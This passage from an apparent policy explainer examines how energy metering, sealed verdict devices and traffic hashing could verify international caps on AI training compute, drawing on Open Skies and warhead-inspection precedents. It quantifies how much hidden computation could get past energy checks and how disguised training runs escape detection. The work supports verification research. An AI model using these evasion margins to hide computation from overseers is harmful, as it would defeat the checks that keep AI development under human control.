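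But 1.16 isn't a safe upper limit for a treaty either. The researchers couldn't control the A100's clock speed, which stayed within about 3% of its average while they measured the declared work. Slower clocks usually go with lower voltage, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage alone could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. An operator can choose the clock speed, so the true range is probably wider than 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The researchers also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, whereas an external meter would add its own errors and include losses in the power supply.

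### How much of the gap is real

To see how much of this uncertainty exists on real hardware, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of tests on another A100. Both tests in a pair included the same declared work and used nearly the same total energy, but one also included extra computation. The verifier would flag a run only if its total energy was more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs.

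| Declared use | Extra computation that the check accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% of capacity | 19% of capacity |
| 15% | 29% |
| 21.6% | 41% |

The extra work was nearly twice the declared work each time. In the last case, one of the repeats came within 1% of triggering the alarm, so 0.41 is the most the researchers could get past this check. The formula gives 0.72 at the same declared use. The true limit for this chip at 21.6% declared use is therefore between 0.41 and 0.72, and the worst case over all levels of use is between 0.41 and 1.16, subject to the uncertainty about clock speed.

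Better measurements might narrow those ranges, but 0.41 is a large amount for a treaty to leave unexplained. At the 50 MW site, 41% of 90 days' capacity would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, as much as the first calculation gave for the site's entire output. This figure gives only a rough sense of scale, because Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their result to a whole site, where the operator can divide the declared work among many chips in different ways.

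### What more information would buy

The bound falls if the verifier learns more, or if the treaty parties accept certain assumptions about hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It also observes the clock speed and where the chip keeps its data | No figure |
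| It re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip is never in a cold, unused state | 0.059 |

#### Re-running the declared work

Re-running the declared work gives by far the largest improvement, because the verifier can measure how much energy the work needs instead of allowing for any value between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. Some error remains because the verifier's chips aren't identical to the operator's. The researchers assumed an error of 0.05 pJ, after finding that four A100s agreed to within 2–3%. With an error of 0.2 pJ, which they use to represent a different make of chip, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

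However, the re-run is informative only if the verifier knows the original clock speed, which no verifier can currently obtain reliably. Without it, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three possible ways to get it: a chip that attests to its own clock readings, a site that locks its clocks, or an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions. The antenna has a drawback for the operator, because Horvath and colleagues found faint traces of a model's weights with a receiver tuned to the same kind of emissions.

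A re-run also risks exposing much more sensitive information than an energy total does, because the verifier needs either the operator's code and data or a trusted computer that can use them without revealing them.

#### Assumptions about the hidden work

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operations do useful work, and it gives the verifier no new information. One layer of a trained language model, run in 8-bit format on real text in two configurations, needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the 0.51 pJ for the artificial operations. It's reasonable to exclude operations that compute nothing, since they pose no threat. But some other useful workload may need less energy than the two configurations measured.

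The last condition narrows the uncertainty in overhead power from 41.2 W to 31.3 W, because a chip that has been working can't have the low overhead of a cold one. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining β of 0.059. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider the alternative assumption that hidden work must use 16-bit numbers because 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. This lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66 and the figure after a re-run from 0.34 to 0.23. The assumption suits the A100 better than newer chips, some of which also support an 8-bit floating-point format.

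#### Is 0.059 good enough?

Developers' estimates of their own training compute must fall within a 30% error margin under European Union rules, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. That margin is one possible yardstick. If declared work uses 40% of capacity, hidden work under the formula could reach about 75% of the declared amount after a re-run, and about 12% with every condition in the table. The result falls within the European margin only with the assumptions about hidden work. That margin is also meant for honest mistakes, so a treaty between rivals might need a stricter one.

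A small fraction of a large site's capacity is still a lot of computation. At the 50 MW site, 5.9% of capacity over 90 days would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the 10^25 FLOP that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024.

### Why a faster meter would not help much

The formula for β uses only the total energy and assumes a perfect meter. Averaging preserves that total, so one reading a month gives the same bound as readings every second. The uncertainty comes from the energy per operation, which more frequent power readings don't measure.

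A longer period doesn't reduce β either. It averages out random meter errors, which the formula already leaves out. Because β is a fraction of capacity, doubling the period doubles the number of operations the verifier can't rule out.

More frequent totals could help if the operator commits to a schedule. Suppose a chip's declared work uses 80% of its capacity on half the days of a month and none on the others. The monthly average is 40%, for which β is 1.11. With daily totals, the verifier can apply the formula to each day, and β is 0.40 on the busy days and 0.26 on the idle ones, or 0.33 on average. Daily totals help because a heavily used machine has little spare capacity, and the monthly average doesn't show that the chip was heavily used on some days.

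Daily totals have no benefit over monthly ones if declared use is 40% on the busy days, because β averages 0.69 either way. Llama 3's utilisation was close to 40%, so daily totals would barely have improved the bound for a similar run.

Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier could probably learn more from a detailed record by modelling how real chips behave, for example how fast their power can change and how they adjust their clocks. Nobody has yet measured how much this would lower β.

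Clock readings would give a verifier another reason to want finer energy data. If operations per joule changed from hour to hour, the verifier would have to multiply each hour's energy by that hour's figure, as in Baker and colleagues' formula. A monthly total wouldn't allow this. The multiplication could happen on site, but the meter would still have to record energy hourly.

Metering more equipment together is likely to weaken the check more than reporting less often. A site meter also covers equipment other than the chips, which makes the overhead more uncertain. If this added 100 W of uncertainty per A100, β after a re-run would rise from 0.34 to about 0.94. For checking how much compute was used, a meter on the supply to the racks that reports once a month would therefore be better than a meter at the grid connection that reports frequently.

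### Clearing a site and proving a breach

An energy total can show that a site had too little energy to break a compute cap. The verifier should base this check on the least energy an operation could need, because assuming typical efficiency would wrongly clear some more efficient sites. The 50 MW calculation implies about 3.5 pJ per operation with everything included, which is seven times the lowest figure measured on the A100.

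At 0.51 pJ per operation, 10^26 operations need 14 GWh before any overhead. At the 2.53 pJ measured for the AI workloads, they need 70 GWh. If a site contained only A100s and their measured range were complete, a verifier could sort its energy total as follows:

- Below 14 GWh, the site could not have reached 10^26 operations.
- Between 14 and 70 GWh, it could not have done so with work like the two AI workloads, but the measurements don't exclude cheaper operations.
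- Above 70 GWh, the verifier can't clear the site on energy alone.

The 5 MW site would use 10.8 GWh in 90 days, so it would pass. A real treaty would need lower thresholds, partly to allow for the uncontrolled clock speed. It would also have to keep lowering them as computing becomes more energy-efficient. Epoch AI assumes that operations per second per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, which would halve the energy needed for a given amount of computation about every three years.

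A high energy total doesn't prove a breach, because the operator may have run its chips inefficiently or left them waiting for data. At 1% utilisation, near the bottom of Baker and colleagues' range, the 50 MW site would have completed only about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. To prove a breach, the verifier needs other evidence, such as logs or a re-run, to establish a minimum amount of computation.

If the verifier assumes high efficiency to catch hidden work, it may accuse an honest operator whose efficiency is low. For example, if the verifier expects 50% utilisation and the operator achieves 40%, the declared work would explain only 80% of the chip-hours, and the other 20% would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its efficiency, perhaps with compensation. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology from one side to the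 other.

The treaty also has to specify which operations count toward the cap. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run is declared at 10^25 FLOP, but the chips carry out 1.5 × 10^25. Both numbers are correct, but the energy total corresponds to the second. If the cap covers only the operations that the model strictly requires, an honest run just below the cap could use as much energy as one well above it.

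### A cap on a site and a cap on a run

All of this concerns the computation at a whole site, but whether a company has broken a cap on individual runs also depends on how it divides that computation among jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A site total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore come from one run above a cap of 10^26, or from a final run of about 10^25 and hundreds of smaller jobs.

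An energy total can still show that a site has complied with a cap on the computation used in a single run, because no run can use more computation than the whole site. If a run is spread over several sites, the verifier has to add their totals together before clearing any of them. The totals also have to cover the whole length of the run, since two monthly totals may each be below the cap but exceed it when added together.

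This check becomes impractical when the cap is low. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of every training run above 10^22 FLOP. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, the 50 MW site would reach that threshold in about 12 minutes, using 0.01% of its energy for the 90 days. An energy total could rule out such a run at a site of that size only if the site had been almost entirely shut down.

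The same draft covers clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A cluster just above that size would need about 18 days of continuous work to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a monthly energy total would be useful there. Energy totals suit high caps, and low caps on small clusters.

### What a total reveals

A rival can use an energy total to estimate how much computing a company has done, perhaps more accurately than the verifier can. The verifier has to consider the worst case, whereas the rival only wants the most likely figure and can assume that the company uses its expensive chips efficiently. When Newkirk and colleagues predicted a server's power from the number of operations in ordinary training, their average error was 11.4%, compared with 27–37% for estimates based on the server's rated power. A rival would have to work from energy back to operations, and would need to know which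 chips and cooling the site uses. Still, an estimate within a few tens of per cent seems realistic for a site that mostly trains models.

Some companies already publish similar information. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosure of its data centres' total power capacity to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. An energy total would also show how heavily the company had used its chips.

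The estimate becomes more useful to rivals when the company releases a model. Suppose two companies release models of similar ability, and energy totals suggest that one used a third as much computation as the other. The less efficient company would learn that a more efficient method exists and roughly how much computation it could save, though not what the method is. That could be enough to change its research priorities or its decision about whether to compete.

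However, the comparison can mislead when a site does more than train one model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5 because it used more for experiments. A rival who saw only the energy totals might have wrongly concluded that GPT-5's final run was larger. The leak is most serious when a site hosts one large run at a time, because that run then uses almost all of the site's energy.

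Longer reporting periods protect the operator only because each total covers more work. This also makes it harder for the verifier to confirm that the site stayed under the cap, because the verifier has to allow for the possibility that all the energy in a total went into a single run.

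## Treaty limits on the sensor, or fine measurement with only a verdict released

The arrangements described so far all give the verifier power or energy readings and rely on those readings being too coarse to reveal the operator's secrets. The alternative is a sealed device that measures in detail but releases only the answer to an agreed question. Arms control has precedents for both, in limits on aerial cameras and in sealed detectors for nuclear warheads.

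### Limits on a camera

The Treaty on Open Skies, which 26 NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take pictures. It limits the sensors' ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate. The text published by the Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets the limit at 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar.

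Limiting the camera alone would not be enough, because the same camera records finer detail from a lower altitude. The treaty therefore has several supporting rules, most of which have a natural counterpart for a power meter.

| Open Skies rule | Possible counterpart for a power meter |
|---|---|
| A resolution limit for each type of sensor | Limits on the filter, averaging window and reporting rate together |
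| Only sensors that every member can buy | A standard meter that both sides can buy and take apart |
| A minimum flying height | A fixed position, because a meter reveals more if someone moves it from a hall to a rack |
| No circling or crossing the same point twice, unless both sides agree | No overlapping averaging windows |
| Sensor covers that open only from outside the aircraft | A disconnect switch that the operator can inspect |
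| No other equipment for collecting signals | No spare measuring channels or radio |

### How members certified the sensors

Under the *Treaty on Open Skies*, members jointly test each type of aircraft before it may fly. Annex D sets out the procedure (text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legal database).

1. The country that owns the aircraft gives the others at least 60 days' notice. It later sends them a description and photographs of each sensor.
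2. Inspectors examine the aircraft on the ground. For film cameras, they also receive a curve that shows how much contrast the lens preserves as details get finer.
3. The aircraft flies over a target painted with groups of black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar that inspectors can distinguish on the film gives the resolution.
4. The countries analyse the results together and write a report. If they can't agree on it, the aircraft may not fly.

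The lens curve is the optical equivalent of the formula for how much of an oscillation survives averaging. To certify a meter, the two sides could connect it to a load that swings at a series of known frequencies and measure how much of each swing appears in the output. They would have to include frequencies well above the reporting rate, because aliasing could let a fast cadence through. They could then use a steady load to check whether the meter still records total energy accurately, which the verifier needs.

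Meeting a sensor limit exactly takes work. According to *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* (1996), engineers had to develop techniques to achieve the resolution set by the Open Skies treaty under varying weather and flight conditions. Each side also has a reason to seek a tolerance that favours it. A treaty on meters would therefore need to state how much of a power swing may remain at each frequency and how large an error in the measured energy is acceptable.

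Processing data after measurement can also undermine a limit. Teledyne Imaging, a camera manufacturer, reports that some in the US Air Force worried that software could sharpen digital images to a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. The two sides should therefore test what an analyst can extract from a meter's output, as well as whether the hardware matches its specification.

Open Skies certification covers only one aircraft of each type, but a meter treaty might involve thousands of devices, and one altered unit could leak a great deal. Inspectors could remove randomly chosen meters and test them in a laboratory. If a member doubts an Open Skies sensor already in use, the sensor's owner has to correct any fault and, on request, demonstrate the sensor in flight. If the dispute continues, it can go to the treaty's commission.

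A country can refuse to approve equipment even if it meets a treaty's requirements. In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 countries examined the Tu-214ON, a new Russian aircraft for Open Skies flights, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Approval had to be unanimous. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018) reports the Russian military's account that every delegation approved the aircraft except the American one, whose leader refused to sign and gave no reason. About a week later, the United States reversed its decision and said that the aircraft and sensor met all the requirements, according to Defense News' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018). Both countries have since left the treaty. A treaty on power meters could reduce the risk from such disputes by keeping the old meters running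 until the parties approve new ones.

A fixed limit can also become outdated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites now offer images at 25 centimetres, finer than the treaty allows. A fixed averaging window for power meters could instead become less protective if training steps get longer.

### Sealed detectors for warheads

Nuclear treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers and inferred the number of warheads. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, expect that future treaties may limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a container is a warhead. Measuring its radiation can help, but a detailed measurement could also reveal how the warhead is built.

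Researchers have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, which is hardware and software between the detector and the inspector. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* sets out two conditions the barrier must meet. It must release only information that isn't sensitive, which protects the warhead's owner, and that information must accurately reflect the measurement, which protects the inspector.

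Brubaker (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two ways to reach a verdict. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain agreed properties, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium, with less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239. This requires no reference warhead, but a plain lump of the right plutonium would pass. A template check compares the object with an earlier measurement of a reference warhead. A fake would have to match more closely, but the inspector must be sure that the reference warhead was genuine, and someone has to store the secret template.

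Sandia built a system of each type, as *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) explains. The template system, TRIS, shows that coarse data and a barrier can work together. It reduces the radiation spectrum to only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). An earlier version has confirmed the identity of plutonium components at Pantex, an American weapons plant, since 1994.

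It is hard to build a device that both sides trust. If the warhead's owner builds it, a hidden switch might make it approve a fake. If the inspectors build it, it might secretly transmit the spectrum. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that it has proved difficult to rule out such switches and leaks. After almost thirty years of research, no system had gained wide acceptance. Their own prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The chip's designers did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so neither side has much reason to suspect that they hid anything in it.

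A barrier can also release more than a yes or no. Glaser and his colleagues propose storing the secret template on punched cards. A public mask laid over the cards would reveal selected features, such as the total count in one part of the spectrum, and hide the rest.

### A verdict from a power meter

The power experiments include both kinds of check. The site-meter tracker checks for an attribute, a steady rhythm, and Kimpson's signature check compares a chip with a template. The tracker seems the better candidate for a sealed device because it needs so little computing. For a five-minute record with two readings a second, it would need roughly 53,000 multiplications to measure the fluctuations and 18,500 comparisons to find the best path. A 6502 could probably do this in the five minutes before the next record was complete.

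One yes-or-no verdict every five minutes is 288 bits a day, the same as an hourly 12-bit energy reading. But at an honest inference site with a 1% false-alarm rate, almost every verdict is "no", so a day's verdicts contain at most about 23 bits of information, most of it due to chance.

The protection depends on always asking the same question. If the verifier could change the test's frequency range, it could ask whether the cadence was in the upper half, then halve the remaining range with each answer. Ten reliable answers would locate the cadence to about one part in a thousand of the original range. The parties would have to agree on the test beforehand, and the device would have to run only that test.

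### MIRI's isolated evaluation

Current designs for AI apply the same idea to network traffic. In a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system with five steps:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. They calculate hashes of it, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes and don't reveal its contents.
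2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. At least three computers check that the data matches the hashes, re-run the work and test whether it follows the rules. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the third.
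5. A result leaves only if the computers agree.

Both sides rely on simple optical parts that they can inspect under a microscope, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

Random sampling limits how much work the verifier has to check. If a fraction p of the work breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the verifier needs 300 samples if p is 1% and 3,000 if p is 0.1%. These numbers don't grow with the size of the data centre. The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every violation it samples.

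Cankaya expects that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the split between training and inference, won't be enough. That seems right for a rule that only approved models may run, or that nobody may use models for fraud. Verifying a compute cap or a complete pause takes less information, so a treaty of that kind may not need a system that records every piece of work.

If the selected work passes, the verifier learns little more than which hashes the computers checked, but a failure could also identify the suspicious hashes. A dishonest computer could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, which would block the result. The timing of a result could also carry a message, though the operator can prevent this by delaying results at random. Cankaya suggests setting a limit on the number of faults, beyond which the parties would investigate. The computers handle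 model weights and customers' data, and the paper warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

The system is still a draft, and some of its parts don't exist yet. In the longer term, Cankaya hopes to replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation took place as stated without revealing its private inputs. These proofs are slow. In one test the paper cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Standard versions also require the model's architecture to be public, though operators want to keep it secret.

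An isolated computer could examine chip telemetry too. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model read power, memory use and other counters to tell whether chips were training a model or running inference, and to estimate that model's size. Under a treaty, the isolated computer could report whether the chips were training or running inference but withhold the size estimate.

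### Fingerprints of a site's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, University of Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2026) concentrates on recording the evidence. It describes a device that sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the content of all traffic and rewrites the parts of each data packet in which an operator could hide a message. Some of the new values have to be random. To prevent either side from controlling them, each commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the device then combines the two.

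A fibre splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building.

The verifier receives only hashes, but the number of hashes may reveal how busy the site's service was. If each hash covers an agreed amount of traffic, the daily count shows how much traffic the site handled. Sending hashes at a constant rate, with dummy hashes to fill the gaps, would hide this.

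A hash of a short record can also reveal the data, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. A 12-bit power reading has only 4,096 possible values, so a verifier could try them all. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to the data before hashing it.

The device is meant to prevent the operator from sending out the results of a hidden training run unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It relies on guards and inspections to block other routes, such as a disk in someone's bag, and on other systems to re-run the work and judge compliance. A power meter would be a useful addition, because a training run that sends nothing out still uses electricity.

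### Coarse readings with random fine windows

A verifier could also receive coarse data most of the time and detailed data occasionally. In one illustrative scheme, which is not a published proposal, a site meter takes ten readings a second and stores them in sealed memory as five-minute records. The verifier receives hourly energy totals and a hash of each record. At the end of each day, the two sides pick a few records at random, using the same commit-and-reveal method as the Oxford device, and the verifier receives those records in full. Each one exposes 5 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 0.35%.

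The five minutes to check must be chosen after the measurement, because an operator who knew the time in advance could stop training then. The data takes up about 1.3 megabytes a day, so storage is not an obstacle.

Suppose that each record has a 27% chance of exposing a hidden run, roughly what the tracker achieved against the most effective disguise, and a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the records were independent, ten of them would expose

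1 − 0.73^10 = 96%

of hidden runs. However, the chance of at least one false alarm at an honest site would be

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

Requiring more than one alarm reduces this problem, as the table shows.

| Records examined | Alarms required | Share of the period exposed | Hidden runs found | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a day | 1 | 0.35% | 27% | 1% |
| 10 in a day | 1 | 3.5% | 96% | 9.6% |
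| 10 in a day | 2 | 3.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 1 a day for 30 days | 3 | 0.35% | 99% | 0.3% |

These figures are optimistic because records from the same run aren't independent, and a disguise that works in one record will probably work in others. In the simulation, 13% of runs with this disguise escaped detection even when the verifier combined every record from a day. If those runs looked exactly like honest work in every record, and the average detection rate stayed at 27%, ten records would expose about 86% of all runs instead of 96%. More records would then add few detections but more false alarms, which may not be independent either.

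At a site that is allowed to train, the exposed share of the day is a poor measure of leakage. At a cadence of 0.9 Hz, five minutes contain 270 steps, enough to measure the average step time to within about 0.6%. The other 99.65% of the day would add little. Random windows mainly protect facts that change or occur rarely, such as restarts and increases in batch size. The scheme therefore suits sites declared to run only inference, where an honest operator has little cadence to reveal. At a training site, it would be safer to send the chosen records to a sealed device that releases only a verdict.

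Either way, a complete fine record exists at the site, and someone could steal it or break the seal.

### After an alarm

If a verifier sees that a site used 3 megawatt-hours when it should have used 2.2, both sides can discuss the same number. A sealed device that reports only "training detected" gives them much less to discuss. The operator may be cheating, but the result may also come from a fault in the device or an innocent service whose power use has a regular rhythm.

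Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the parties can dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, a cheat has little to fear, but if they treat every alarm as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. The paper recommends a procedure, agreed in advance, that reveals progressively more until the cause is clear. It doesn't specify the steps. For a power monitor, they might be:

1. The device repeats the test on the stored record, which would expose a temporary computing error.
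2. It tests more records, chosen at random. If the alarm was a statistical accident, most of them should pass.
3. The operator names the work that caused the alarm and runs it again under supervision. The device reports whether the two records match.
4. The device releases one more feature of the original record, such as the size of the swing, in the same way as a mask over Glaser's punched cards.
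5. Inspectors visit the site and examine the machines.

An operator would want a limit on how often the verifier could start this procedure, because the verifier could use an oversensitive test to extract information one alarm at a time. Honest sites would also trigger the procedure by chance. With 100 honest sites each producing ten records a day, there would be nearly ten investigations a day if one alarm were enough to start one, and about three a week if two were required.

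### Which approach would rivals accept?

The best argument for a coarse sensor is that it still protects sensitive details when other safeguards fail. A thief, a corrupt inspector or a better algorithm can't extract a detail that the meter never recorded. Both sides can test the meter with an ordinary load, and neither has to trust complicated software. But the negotiators have to choose the resolution before they know how people will train models, or disguise training, ten years later. If the resolution turns out to be too coarse, nobody can recover the missing evidence.

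A barrier keeps the evidence. Cankaya points out that a verifier can re-examine old records with new software, so an operator who cheats today has to anticipate future detection methods. The stored records also make the barrier dangerous for the operator, because they could leak, and the history of warhead inspection is discouraging. A barrier in a data centre might have to work without a leak for years, whereas an inspector measures a warhead only once or a few times. However, several computers that check one another may be easier to accept than the single trusted device that warhead researchers have been trying to build.

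For a compute cap, a barrier can also hide the energy total, which longer reporting periods would still reveal. A sealed meter could add up the energy, compare the total with an agreed threshold and report only whether the site stayed below it. This takes one addition per reading and one comparison at the end, far less processing than a warhead detector has to do, so it may be the easiest barrier for two rivals to build and trust.
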